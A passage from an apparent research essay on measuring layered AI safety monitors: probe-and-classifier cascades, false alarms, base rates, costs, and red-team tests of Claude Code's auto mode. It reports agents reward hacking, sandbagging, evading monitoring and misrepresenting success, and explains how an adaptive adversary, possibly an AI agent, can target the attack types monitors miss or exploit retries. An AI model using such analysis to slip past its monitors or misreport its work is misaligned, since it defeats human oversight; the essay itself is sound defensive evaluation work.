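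A probe takes little compute because it reads activity the model has already computed. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) estimate that a probe on one open model would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. Their system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The table compares it with three earlier designs. A serious breach is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

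| System | Relative computing cost | Live traffic refused | Serious breaches found by hired testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 queries |
| One classifier for the whole conversation | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

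In the cascade of two classifiers, the small one used about a third as much compute as the larger one and examined all traffic, while the larger one examined about 10%. Each conversation therefore used an average of 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute of one run of the larger classifier, and the small classifier accounted for 77% of that. A probe in place of the small classifier uses almost no compute and passes on about 5.5% of traffic, so the average falls to 0.055 runs, about one-eighth as much, which matches the reported reduction. The probe system uses about one-fortieth as much compute as the single classifier, but a factor of three in that saving came from a more efficient version of the larger classifier rather than from layering.

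The claim about refusals needs more care. Cunningham and colleagues contrast their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% reported in an earlier Anthropic paper. But in their own comparison, the oldest design had a refusal rate of 0.073%, and the other two had lower rates than the new one. All these rates are low, and they include any justified refusals, so the false-positive rates should be no higher.

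On live traffic, the probe escalates 5.5% of conversations and the system refuses 0.05%, so only about one escalated conversation in 110 ends in a refusal. Since nearly all traffic is harmless, the second step must clear about 99% of the probe's false alarms. Auto mode's reasoning stage cleared 95%. Anthropic also published how many dangerous actions that stage let through, but Cunningham and colleagues don't report how many weapons requests the probe fails to escalate or how many the second step clears by mistake. The closest they come is saying that, in the cascade of two classifiers, they set the first classifier's threshold to flag "the vast majority" of examples from internal tests.

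The breach counts can't fill that gap, because they measure the whole system and depend on the testers' skill and persistence. The counts are also small. One breach in 198,000 queries is 0.5 per 100,000, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.01 to 2.8. The rates for the other three designs, 0.9 to 1.9, all fall inside that interval. The tests support the conclusion that the new system is hard to break, but they don't establish that it is harder to break than the ones it replaced.

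For an escalated conversation, the system bases its final decision on a weighted sum of the two layers' scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe and 45% on the classifier. The probe therefore affects the outcome twice, first by determining whether the classifier runs at all and again through the combined score. A low probe score can keep a conversation from being flagged even when the classifier's score is very high, which couldn't happen under the union rule. The classifier's stand-alone recall would not show how the pair performs, and so far neither that figure nor the pair's recall is available for the system in use.

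### Google's version

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade meant to detect people asking Google's model for help with cyberattacks. The cascade applies two thresholds to the probe's score. It treats prompts below the lower threshold as harmless and prompts above the upper one as attacks. It sends only the prompts in between to a language model, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose verdict is final.

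This is neither the union rule nor the confirmation rule, because exactly one layer decides each case:

combined recall = share of attacks the probe flags outright + (share of attacks it defers × the language model's recall on those)

Suppose the probe flags 60 of 100 attacks, dismisses 10, and defers 30 to the language model, which catches 24. Combined recall is 84%. Improving the language model could raise it to at most 90%, because the 10 dismissed attacks never reach that stage.

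Kramár and colleagues report that sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than either the probe or Flash alone, and that a cascade can beat Flash at roughly one-fiftieth of its cost. One-fiftieth is only 2%, so either the prompts sent to Flash were much shorter than average or the two results come from different settings. The error bars are wide, and Kramár and colleagues advise caution in ranking the methods.

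The error rate they use is a weighted average in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a miss. This weighting is sensible for choosing thresholds when almost every prompt is harmless, but it hides how many attacks get through. They state in the introduction that the cascade also missed fewer attacks than Flash alone, but the chart they refer to plots the weighted error. The main text doesn't give the cascade's miss rate for each kind of attack or the share of attacks that the probe defers, since the 8% is a share of all prompts. None of the three quantities in the formula above is therefore available.

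Kramár and colleagues report many more figures for the separate components. They tested 16 versions of probes and language models on nine sets of prompts. The table shows the results for Flash and for the probe they selected for the cascade.

| | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacks missed** | | |
| Short prompts | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Very long prompts | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Conversations that turn malicious | 26.3% | 13.5% |
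| Known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks that another model had disguised | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| **Harmless prompts flagged** | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary very long prompts | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Legitimate security questions | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Legitimate security conversations | 11.5% | 19.7% |

The probe costs less than one ten-thousandth as much as Flash and does better on known jailbreaks and legitimate security questions, but it misses about twice as many of the disguised attacks and malicious conversations. A single average would have hidden most of these differences. Kramár and colleagues' findings shaped the probes Google later deployed, though Google may not use this exact cascade. Cunningham and colleagues measured refusals on a month of live traffic but reported much less about the individual stages.

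### How different the layers' signals are

Pairing a probe with a language model should work well if the two detect different things. To look for this, Cunningham and colleagues compared how a probe, a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5 and a smaller classifier ranked about 7,000 conversations from attempts to misuse Claude by how suspicious they were. The smaller classifier's ranking agreed more with the Haiku classifier's ranking than the probe's did. The researchers take this to mean that the probe picks up signals that the classifiers don't, even though all three were trained on similar data.

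However, a rank correlation is only indirect evidence about misses, because it covers the whole ranking rather than just the cases that fall below both thresholds. Two layers may rank the conversations they both flag in different orders and still miss exactly the same attacks. It is also possible for their rankings to be similar overall while they miss different attacks.

Cunningham and colleagues have a better argument in their results from combining the layers. They set every version to refuse 0.1% of a standard collection of chatbot conversations, so no combination could do better simply by flagging more. Averaging the scores of the two classifiers helped a little, and averaging the probe with the larger classifier helped considerably more. That would be expected if the larger classifier's errors overlap less with the probe's than with the small classifier's. But the probe was also more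 accurate than the small classifier it replaced, which would improve the result even if the overlap were the same. Cunningham and colleagues also chose the weights that worked best on the test data, so the gains may be slightly exaggerated.

Google's table allows a rough check of whether the layers share weaknesses. The probe and Flash have different strengths, but both do worst on the disguised attacks and the conversations that turn malicious. If the five kinds of attack were equally common, the probe would miss 16.5% of them and Flash 11.5%. Multiplying those averages gives an estimate of 1.9% for attacks missed by both. Multiplying the two miss rates within each kind of attack, then averaging the products, gives 2.7%. The 0.8-point difference is the covariance in Littlewood and Miller's formula, and because it is positive, even these two layers tend to be weak on the same kinds of attack.

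The 2.7% estimate still depends on the layers' misses being independent within each kind of attack, which the table can't confirm. On short attacks, the probe and Flash each miss 8.6%. Independence would put joint misses at 0.7%, but they could be anywhere from zero to 8.6%. Kramár and colleagues ran both layers on the same prompts, so counting the attacks that both layers missed would give the true figure without a new experiment.

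## False alarms and the cost of another layer

A developer can raise any system's recall by adding a layer that flags more cases, even if the layer can't tell bad cases from harmless ones. For example, a monitor might have 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. A second layer that flags 10% of cases at random would catch a tenth of the bad cases that the monitor missed, which would raise combined recall under the union rule to 91%. The table shows the results for 10,000 actions, 100 of them bad.

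| | Monitor alone | Monitor and random layer |
|---|---|---|
| Bad actions caught, of 100 | 90 | 91 |
| Harmless actions flagged, of 9,900 | 99 | 1,079 |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 10.9% |
| Precision | 48% | 8% |

The developer could truthfully announce that a second layer had raised recall, but that layer adds 980 false alarms to catch one more attack. A layer that recognised one rare kind of attack and flagged nothing else might also add one point of recall. Readers can tell the two layers apart only if the developer publishes false-positive rates for each layer and for the whole system.

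### Combining false-positive rates

Under the union rule, a harmless case goes unflagged only if every layer leaves it alone. If the layers raise false alarms independently, at rates f₁ to fₙ, then:

combined false-positive rate = 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₙ)

For the monitor and the random layer, this gives 1 − 0.99 × 0.90 = 10.9%. When the rates are low, the result is close to their sum, so five layers at 1% each would flag 4.9% of harmless cases. If the layers' false alarms aren't independent, the combined rate can be anywhere from the highest single rate to the sum of all the rates.

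Under the union rule, the system raises fewer false alarms in total when its layers share some of them, but shared misses lower its recall. The invented filter and monitor have false-positive rates of 2% and 1%. If their false alarms were independent, they would share only about two and flag 295 harmless actions in total. They share 27, so the total is 270.

Under the confirmation rule, only those 27 shared false alarms remain, about 14 times as many as expected if the layers raised false alarms independently. The combined false-positive rate is the first layer's rate multiplied by the share of its false alarms that the second layer confirms. In Anthropic's March test of auto mode, the reasoning stage confirmed only about 5% of the fast stage's false alarms, so the false-positive rate fell from 8.5% to 0.4%.

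A later layer may confirm many more false alarms if it relies on the earlier layer's judgment. *Audit Without Verification* (2026) tested a model that audited chains of Claude agents and had been told that there might be no defect to find. The auditor almost never accused an agent unless another agent had already raised an alarm. But when that alarm was false, it named a culprit in 62.6% of cases, compared with 40.4% of the cases that had a real defect. A developer who tested this auditor only on cases without alarms would measure a false-positive rate near zero and expect the auditor to remove almost every false alarm. The developer has to test it on the earlier layer's false alarms to find out how many it removes.

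### Comparing systems fairly

Many language-model monitors give each case a score, and the developer chooses the cutoff above which a case is flagged. *RH-Detect* (2026), for instance, prompts the monitor for a probability from 0 to 100 that a transcript contains reward hacking, which means gaming a task's scoring instead of doing the task as intended. Lowering the cutoff raises both recall and the false-positive rate. Comparing two systems' recalls is therefore fair only if the systems have the same false-positive rate or send the same number of cases to reviewers.

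The same applies when comparing a system before and after it gains a layer. The developer should lower the old system's cutoff until it raises as many false alarms as the new one, then compare their recalls. The random layer fails this test. If the monitor's scores contain any useful information about the cases below its cutoff, lowering the cutoff until the false-positive rate reaches 10.9% will catch more than 91% of bad cases.

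When a monitor gives only yes-or-no verdicts, a rougher check is possible. Among the cases the old system did not flag, the new layer should flag a larger share of the bad ones than of the harmless ones. A random layer flags 10% of each. The invented filter flags 53% of the bad actions that the monitor missed and 1.7% of the harmless actions that it did not flag.

Anthropic's paid testers refused only six (5.2%) of the dangerous commands that the classifier allowed. Anthropic did not publish how often the testers refused harmless commands. If that rate was close to the 3% of requests that ordinary users refuse, six refusals are too few to show that the testers did better than chance on the commands the classifier missed.

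A fixed limit on false alarms also has to be shared among the layers. Three independent layers with false-positive rates of 5% would together flag 14.3% of harmless cases. To keep the total at 5%, each would have to run at about 1.7% and would catch fewer bad cases. Whether three strict layers have higher recall than one looser layer depends on the layers, so the developer has to test both arrangements.

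The false alarm rate also depends on which harmless cases are tested. Google's probe flagged legitimate security questions nearly ten times as often as ordinary short prompts. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) separates agents that honestly completed a task from agents that honestly failed, and reports false alarms for each group. A test with only successful runs could hide a monitor's tendency to mistake incompetence for cheating. *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (2026) recommends reporting an auditor's recall together with its unsupported findings and its behaviour on cases without any defect. If only recall were reported, an auditor could get a perfect score by reporting one real defect and ten imaginary ones.

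### When bad cases are rare

In that March test, auto mode's classifier caught 83% of dangerous actions and flagged 0.4% of harmless ones. If it examined 10,000 actions and 10 were dangerous, it would catch about 8 of them and flag about 40 of the 9,990 harmless ones. Only about 8 of its 48 flags would be correct. The table shows how precision changes with the base rate.

| Base rate | Bad actions caught | Harmless actions flagged | Precision |
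|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 83 | 40 | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.3 | 40 | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.83 | 40 | 2% |

The number of false alarms barely changes, because nearly all the actions are harmless in every row. The general formula is:

correct flags per false alarm = (bad cases ÷ harmless cases) × (recall ÷ false-positive rate)

For this classifier, recall divided by the false-positive rate is about 208, so half of its flags are correct when about one action in 200 is bad. Weaker detectors' flags are correct far less often. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* that if 1% of research projects were sabotaged, only about 1.6% of the audits their human auditors flagged would involve sabotage.

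A test set full of bad cases has the opposite effect and can make a poor monitor look precise. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) tested a monitor that had to flag prompts telling a model to cheat. The prompts were written by an automatic optimiser, and a flag counted as correct if the prompt led to cheating at least 20% of the time. In three settings, the monitor's precision was 95%, 94% and 94%, but its false-positive rates were 54%, 4% and 5%. In the first setting, about 91% of the prompts led to cheating, so flagging every prompt would have given about 91% precision. Many of the false positives in that setting did tell the model to cheat, and counted as false only because the model didn't follow them often enough to reach the 20% threshold.

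Base rates for real agents are hard to find. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 coding sessions and found severe attempts to evade monitoring in about 2% of them. Agents also seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of sessions, and some sessions may have had both problems. A session usually contains many actions, so the base rate per action is probably much lower.

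### Auditing agents' logs

In November 2026, OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reported that AI models caught about 98% of reward hacking in agents' logs but raised three false alarms for every two real catches. The article almost certainly describes *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026), a pilot study published as a blog post in October.

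Hall and Thompson used a collection of 10,919 transcripts that METR (2025) assembled from agents working on software and research tasks. People had checked 2,690 of these, including 1,014 harmless runs and 103 in which an agent cheated without being told to. The collection also includes examples of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. METR produced most of these by instructing Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sabotage its work, then having another model remove any mention of the instruction from Claude's reasoning.

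In METR's original test, a monitor read each transcript in pieces and gave a score from 0 to 10. METR estimated that its researchers could handle a false-positive rate of about 5% during an evaluation, and compared monitors at that rate. The best monitors caught 87% of reward hacking and 78% of sandbagging.

Hall and Thompson repeated the test with GPT-5, GPT-5 nano, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They also tried Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, but both refused the task. At the same 5% false-positive rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging.

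OpenTools attributes the 98% on reward hacking to GPT-5, which was already METR's best monitor overall, so the improvement does not seem to come from newer models. The two tests may have used different cases, since METR released only 7,179 of its transcripts. METR's 87% is also based on only 103 examples, which gives it a 95% confidence interval of about 79% to 92%.

Both tests probably overstate recall on misbehaviour in general. METR found the reward hacks partly by looking for suspicious scores and keywords, so subtler cheating may be missing from the test data. It also warns that its prompted examples are often obvious, and that some sandbagging may leave no trace in a transcript.

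The ratio of 3,000 false alarms to 2,000 catches depends on the share of logs that are bad, so it needs adjusting for traffic with a different base rate. An auditor with 98% recall and a 5% false-positive rate would produce that ratio if about one log in 30 were bad. If one in 1,000 were bad, the same auditor would raise 51 false alarms for every catch. METR says that the frequencies in its collection are not meaningful base rates, so they are not a sound basis for predicting reviewers' workload.

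A stricter cutoff would reduce the workload, but METR found that its monitors rarely gave scores between the two extremes, which leaves little room to adjust. Measuring a very low false-positive rate takes many harmless transcripts. Even if a monitor raised no false alarms on METR's 1,014 reviewed runs, its true rate could be about 0.3%. Adding the 8,229 runs that METR presumed harmless would not solve the problem, because METR expects about 6% of those labels to be wrong. A perfect monitor could therefore appear to have a 6% false-positive rate on them.

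Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested are not a feasible way to catch nearly every bad case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. The second conclusion holds only if the developer knows the false-positive rate precisely. Suppose 2% of logs are bad and an auditor has 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate. It will flag 6.7% of logs, more than three times the true share. Subtracting the expected false alarms recovers the 2%, but a developer who thought the false-positive rate was 6% would estimate 0.8%, and one who thought it was 4% would estimate 3.1%.

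### The cost of one more catch

The cost of an extra layer depends on how many cases it examines and how many it flags, and its benefit depends on how many additional bad cases the system catches. Dividing one by the other gives a figure that a budget holder can use:

cost per additional catch = (computing + delay + reviewer time + blocked work) ÷ additional bad cases caught

Each quantity is the difference between the system with the layer and the system without it. Suppose the company in the filter-and-monitor example, with its 10,000 actions, already runs the filter. It adds the monitor under the union rule and holds every flagged action until a reviewer has read it. The monitor examines the 9,722 actions that the filter did not flag, catches 13 more bad ones and flags 72 more harmless ones. The prices in the table are invented.

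| | Amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | 9,722 actions at 1 cent each | $97 |
| Delay | 2 seconds per action, or 5.4 hours, at $20 an hour | $108 |
| Reviewer time | 85 flags at 5 minutes each and $90 an hour | $638 |
| Blocked work | 72 harmless actions at $10 each | $720 |
| **Total** | | **$1,563** |

Each additional catch costs $1,563 ÷ 13, or about $120, so the monitor is worth adding only if catching one of those 13 actions saves the company more than that. The average cost per catch for the two layers together is about $61, which understates the cost of the monitor's additional catches because it includes the filter's catches. Those cost about $51 each at the same prices, ignoring the filter's small computing cost.

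If only 10 of the 10,000 actions were bad, the monitor would catch 1.3 more of them on average and cost almost as much to run, so each additional catch would cost over $1,100. The random layer from the start of the section needs no computing and causes no delay, but its 980 extra false alarms bring the cost of its one additional catch to about $17,000, even with 100 bad actions. A developer who counted only computing costs would think the random layer was the cheapest.

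Computing can still be expensive when the cases are long. METR (2026) used roughly $400,000 in API credits to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, in which agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long. That is about $300 per transcript, although the credits also paid for analysing other material, such as the agents' message board.

Under the confirmation rule, a new layer saves money by removing false alarms, but it also clears some bad actions that earlier layers flagged, so the useful figure is the saving per bad action cleared. If 10 of 10,000 actions are bad, auto mode's reasoning stage would remove about 810 false alarms and wrongly clear about one bad action. At the prices in the table, a false alarm costs $17.50, so the stage would save about $14,000 per bad action cleared, before its own computing costs. The saving would be far smaller if a false alarm cost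 only a few cents.

### When the agent can retry

Anthropic argues that false alarms in auto mode do little harm. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent learns the reason and usually finds another way to continue, so a false positive leads to only "a single retry". This is a fair objection to charging $10 for every blocked action. It holds when the system checks actions before they run, nobody has to read the flag, a brief delay does no harm and the agent has another acceptable way to do the job.

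However, Anthropic added the reasoning stage to cut false alarms and accepted more missed actions in return. That would be a strange choice if each false alarm cost only a few cents, which suggests that retries cost more than that.

One likely reason is that auto mode limits how often the agent can be blocked. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it hands control to the user, or ends the run if the agent is unattended. At the fast stage's false-positive rate of 8.5%, a harmless session would reach 20 blocks after about 235 examined actions. At the full classifier's 0.4%, it would take about 5,000.

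False alarms can also reduce recall. When a session reaches the limit, Claude Code falls back to manual approval, which caught far fewer dangerous commands than the classifier in Anthropic's comparison. Enough false alarms could therefore cause the classifier to be replaced with a weaker check, when the user may already be tired of approving requests.

Retries can also help a dangerous action get through. If each attempt had an independent 83% chance of being caught, the chance that at least one of three attempts got through would be 43%. The real figure is probably lower, because verdicts on similar attempts are likely to be correlated. Even so, a developer who relies on retries should measure recall over the whole series of attempts.

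False alarms also tend to cluster in particular kinds of work. In Ji and colleagues' tests of maintenance tasks, the classifier blocked 32% of the authorised actions it examined. If a user asks an agent to delete a particular branch and the classifier blocks the deletion, the agent may have no other way to do the job. Repeating the request could then use up the three allowed blocks within seconds.

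A count of blocks can't show whether the classifier is stopping harm or interrupting harmless work. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, include a block, and calls this evidence that the classifier is "doing real work without slowing legitimate tasks". But at a false-positive rate of 0.4%, about 10% of harmless sessions would also include a block if each had about 26 examined actions. Better evidence would be the share of blocked actions that were harmless, and how many of the affected tasks the agent still finished without a person's help.

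## When an adversary concentrates on the strongest layer

Every recall figure so far is an average over a test set whose builders chose the mix of cases. Apollo Research, for example, tests monitors on 2,904 coding transcripts, each containing a known failure that a model planted. Safety and security failures are the most common type only because one of the three transcript sources contains nothing else. A different choice of sources could change the same monitor's average recall.

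When a test contains several types of bad case, the average is:

recall = (share of type 1 × recall on type 1) + (share of type 2 × recall on type 2) + …

A developer can measure the recall on each type, but the shares depend on what people and agents try to do. An adversary, meaning a person or an AI agent who chooses actions with the monitors in mind, can change the shares by doing more of whatever the system misses. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, apply the same kind of weighted average to pairs of systems that detect intruders on computer networks. They wanted evaluators to report results for each type of attack, because attackers control the mix, but found that published tests often gave only averages.

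### Recall on the worst type

The table shows an invented three-layer system, tested on 1,000 bad cases of three types. Within each type, the layers' misses are independent.

| | Type P | Type Q | Type R | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 800 | 150 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Recall of layer 1 | 95% | 90% | 0% | 89.5% |
| Recall of layer 2 | 60% | 50% | 20% | 56.5% |
| Recall of layer 3 | 50% | 20% | 25% | 44.3% |
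| **Combined recall, union rule** | **99%** | **96%** | **40%** | **95.6%** |

The system catches 95.6% of bad cases only while type R stays rare. Littlewood and Strigini point out that once somebody finds a hole in a system's security, intruders may use it intensively until the owner fixes it. If type R grew to half of all bad cases, combined recall would fall to about 69%, and if an adversary used nothing else, it would fall to 40%. This 40% is the worst-type recall, the lowest combined recall on any type. If the recall on each type stays the same, no change in the mix of types can push the average below it.

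Average recall can also mislead a developer about which layer to keep. Layer 3 has the lowest recall overall, and dropping it would lower combined recall by only about two percentage points. But it has the highest recall of the three on type R, and dropping it would halve the worst-type recall, from 40% to 20%.

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) measured something similar in a real stack of seven safeguards around a small chatbot. One filter blocked every prompt of one harmful type and none of the other two. With equal numbers of each type, its average recall would be 33%, far from its recall on any of them. A probe blocked 89%, 22% and 0% of the three types. Only the strongest layer, a separate classifier, was consistent, blocking 96% to 98% of each type.

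A worst-type figure covers only the types that somebody thought to test, and a broad type may hide a narrower one that the system always misses. Dividing the test into narrower types helps with the second problem but leaves fewer cases of each type. If the true recall is 90% on every one of 20 types and the test has ten cases of each, there is a 77% chance that at least one type will show a recall of 70% or less. A developer who finds a weak type should therefore test it again with new cases.

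### An outage and a targeted attack

If a bug disabled layer 1, the strongest layer in the invented system, the other two layers would catch 640 cases of type P, 90 of type Q and 20 of type R, for a recall of 75%. This figure applies to an outage, in which a layer stops working but the bad cases stay the same. Zhuang and Bier (2007) note that defending against an intentional attack differs from defending against a natural disaster because attackers can adapt to the defences.

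An adversary who can't switch off layer 1 can still look for cases it misses. In the test, it missed 105 cases: 40 of type P, 15 of type Q and all 50 of type R. The other layers caught 61 of those, or 58%. This is lower than the 75% because almost half of the cases layer 1 misses are type R, and the other layers are weak on type R too. The same gap appears in Anthropic's comparison, where human testers caught 13.6% of all dangerous commands but 5.2% of those the classifier missed. The two systems with 91% combined recall would have no gap, because their layers were independent.

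Even 58% may be too optimistic, because layer 1's misses in a test happen by chance. An adversary who knows the whole system can choose cases that the other layers also tend to miss. Here those are type R cases, and recall falls to 40%.

Littlewood and Strigini recommend what they call tailored diversity, in which each layer is especially strong against whatever is most likely to get past the others. Suppose the developer replaces layer 3 with a monitor that catches 80% of type R and nothing else.

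| | Original layer 3 | Specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone recall of the third layer | 44% | 4% |
| Combined recall | 95.6% | 96.9% |
| Recall without layer 1 | 75% | 60% |
| Recall on cases that layer 1 misses | 58% | 70% |
| Worst-type recall | 40% | 84% |

The specialist makes the system weaker during an outage of the strongest layer but much stronger against a targeted attack. If a developer published only the recall without the strongest layer, adding the specialist would look like a mistake. A developer who judged layers by their stand-alone recall would never have added it.

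Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack relied heavily on one layer. On 800 harmful prompts that every layer examined, the strongest layer blocked 786 and the next best blocked 30. They then tested whole stacks against an adversary that adapted to each one. With all seven layers running, about 2% of attempts succeeded. Without the strongest layer, 57% did, compared with 74% when the chatbot had no safeguards. Combining results from separate tests of the six remaining layers had given a predicted success rate of 47%, which made the stack look stronger than it was.

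The strongest layer's score also depended on the adversary. With only that layer in place, one adversary succeeded in 3% of attempts and a second in 19%, even though the second searched about a thirtieth as many candidate prompts. These experiments used small models with public weights, so the percentages may not carry over to larger commercial systems. More generally, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that developers have made safeguards more robust but attackers still succeed at a high rate.

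### Attackers who can choose

Cárdenas, Baras and Seamon (2006), in *A Framework for the Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, object that evaluations usually assume intruders won't change their behavior after a detector is installed. They propose choosing the detector that does best against the worst type of attack, instead of the one that does best on average. They also reduce the recall measured in a test to allow for new attacks. In one example, they assume that 10% of attacks will escape detection however well the detector did in the test.

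That allowance may be too small even without an adaptive adversary. Their example detector caught all 13 attacks in two weeks of test records. With the same settings, on three other weeks of records from the same collection, its errors cost about two and a half times as much per program run, although attacks were rarer.

Game theorists study how an attacker responds to a defence. *Security Game with Non-additive Utilities and Multiple Attacker Resources* (2017) describes the basic model, in which a defender spreads limited resources over several targets and an attacker chooses one of them. The US Coast Guard and the Federal Air Marshal Service use models of this kind.

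Bier (2005), in *Choosing What to Protect*, assumes that the attacker can observe the defences and picks the target whose value multiplied by the chance of success is highest. The targets can be places or different types of attack on one place. Strengthening one target then makes an attack on the others more likely, and Bier shows that a target can even be "too secure".

Suppose that in the invented system, a successful case of type P is worth 100 times as much to the adversary as one of type R, but either would cost the company $1 million. The adversary has a 1% chance of success with type P and a 60% chance with type R, so type P has the higher expected value for the adversary (100 × 1% = 1, compared with 1 × 60% = 0.6). The company's expected loss from an attempt is then $10,000. If the developer raises recall on type P from 99% to 99.5%, the expected value of type P falls to 0.5, the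 adversary switches to type R, and the company's expected loss from an attempt rises to $600,000.

The example assumes that the adversary knows the recalls and always attacks something. Bier also considers attackers who give up when an attack isn't worthwhile. If this adversary attacked only when an attack was worth at least 0.7, the same improvement would have stopped it from attacking. A developer seldom knows which kind of adversary it faces, but improving recall on type R would help against both.

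Having to cover every type is expensive. Shojaeighadikolaei and Paarporn (2026), in *Networked Multi-Resource Defense Capabilities in a General Lotto Game*, study a game in which the defence holds only if it is sufficient against every type of attack. They start from a known result for a simpler version, in which each side has one budget to divide among n types. With α = n × attacker's budget ÷ defender's budget, the defender's chance of success is:

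1 − α/2 if α is at most 1, and 1/(2α) if α is larger

A defender with four times the attacker's budget can guarantee a 75% chance of success against two types of attack, whatever the attacker does. The guaranteed chance falls to 50% with four types and 25% with eight. In Shojaeighadikolaei and Paarporn's own version, one resource can work against several types, as a language-model monitor might. Budgets in such games are abstract, so the formula can't predict any monitor's recall, but it shows why a system that is strong against two types of attack may be weak against eight.

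### Repeated attempts

Recall also describes a single attempt, and an adversary may make many. Suppose an adversary makes ten attempts against a system with 90% recall, and each has an independent 10% chance of getting through. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. The chance that all ten go unnoticed is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion.

Which figure matters depends on what happens after a detection.

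| After the first detection | Chance that at least one of ten attempts gets through |
|---|---|
| The adversary can carry on | 65% |
| The adversary makes three more attempts before anyone responds | 34% |
| The activity ends at once | 10% |

If one detection ends the activity, for instance because the company shuts the agent down, the 65% no longer applies, and the adversary has to succeed on the first attempt. Bier's attacker likewise chooses only one target, because the first attack may lead to the attacker's capture. If the harm takes several steps that must all go unnoticed, the adversary's chance of success falls to 0.1% for three steps and one in ten billion for ten. The 65% applies to a system that blocks an action and lets the agent try again, as auto mode does until the agent reaches its limit on blocks.

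Both calculations assume that attempts are independent. At the opposite extreme, the system always catches 90% of cases and always misses the other 10%, and the adversary repeats one case ten times. Either all ten attempts then get through, which has a 10% chance, or none do. Correlation between attempts therefore makes retries less dangerous, but it also makes it much less safe to assume that somebody will eventually notice.

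Alotaibi and Ahmed's results suggest that the correlation can be strong. They repeated their first adversary's search three times, and the correlation between the runs' successes against the strongest layer averaged 0.54. At that level, a harmful request that got past the layer in one run would get past it in another about 56% of the time, compared with 3% if the runs were independent. This estimate is rough because each run had only about three successes.

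Evaluators who make repeated attempts should therefore report results for each scenario as well as for each attempt. For example, Trajectory Labs measured a 5.83% success rate against OpenAI's Codex with its reviewer on, which is 42 successes in 720 attempts (ten attempts at each of 72 scenarios). An adversary with ten attempts per scenario would succeed in five scenarios (7%) if the successes were concentrated in as few scenarios as possible, and in 42 (58%) if no scenario had more than one success. Anthropic's announcement does not include the per-scenario counts needed to determine the actual figure.

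### Apollo Research's test of auto mode

Apollo Research's test of Claude Code's classifier shows how a developer can measure a layer against people trying to defeat it. Apollo's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes the test as a pilot meant to develop Apollo's testing methods. Over two weeks, Apollo inserted attacks into real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set of the successful ones. By Anthropic's figures, strengthening the classifier cut the miss rate from 12% to 7% across that set and a second set that Anthropic never saw.

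The held-out result (about half of the old misses caught, about 2% of the old catches lost) is the stronger evidence, because Anthropic could not have adjusted the classifier to fit those attacks. The 7% figure includes the shared set, so it may slightly overstate performance.

Whether the new version misses fewer attacks overall also depends on how many the old version missed. Catching half of the old misses and losing 2% of the old catches lowers the miss rate only if the old version missed more than about 3.8% of attacks. On a type of attack where it missed just 1%, the same changes would raise the miss rate to about 2.5%. The attacks came from three datasets, covering broad failures, data leaks and safety-related threats. Anthropic's overall figures don't show whether the classifier got worse on any of them.

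Running the same attacks against both versions also doesn't test the new version against an adversary who studies it and looks for what it still misses. That test would require a new round of attacks after every major change, like the ones Alotaibi and Ahmed ran against each of their stacks.

Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, because Apollo designed the attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses and made them more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. The miss rate could be lower on an agent's ordinary mistakes and higher against an adversary with more than two weeks to prepare.

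## Measuring layers in live use

A company can't calculate the miss rate on real traffic from its logs, because people usually check only the cases the stack flags. Even after months of use and millions of recorded verdicts, nobody knows how many bad cases the stack let through.

Suppose the invented filter and monitor run under the confirmation rule, and a reviewer correctly judges every case that both flag. The filter flags 80 of the 100 bad actions, and the monitor confirms 72 of those. The reviewer reads these 72 along with 27 false alarms, so the company's records contain only 72 bad actions, all of which both layers flagged. Based on those records, each layer has a recall of 100%. If users later report three of the 28 bad actions that got through, the system's apparent recall falls to 72 of 75, or 96%, while its true recall is 72%.

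Medical statisticians call this verification bias. It can arise whenever a test's result affects who gets the definitive check, and it is why the German breast-screening study could report a combined recall of 100%.

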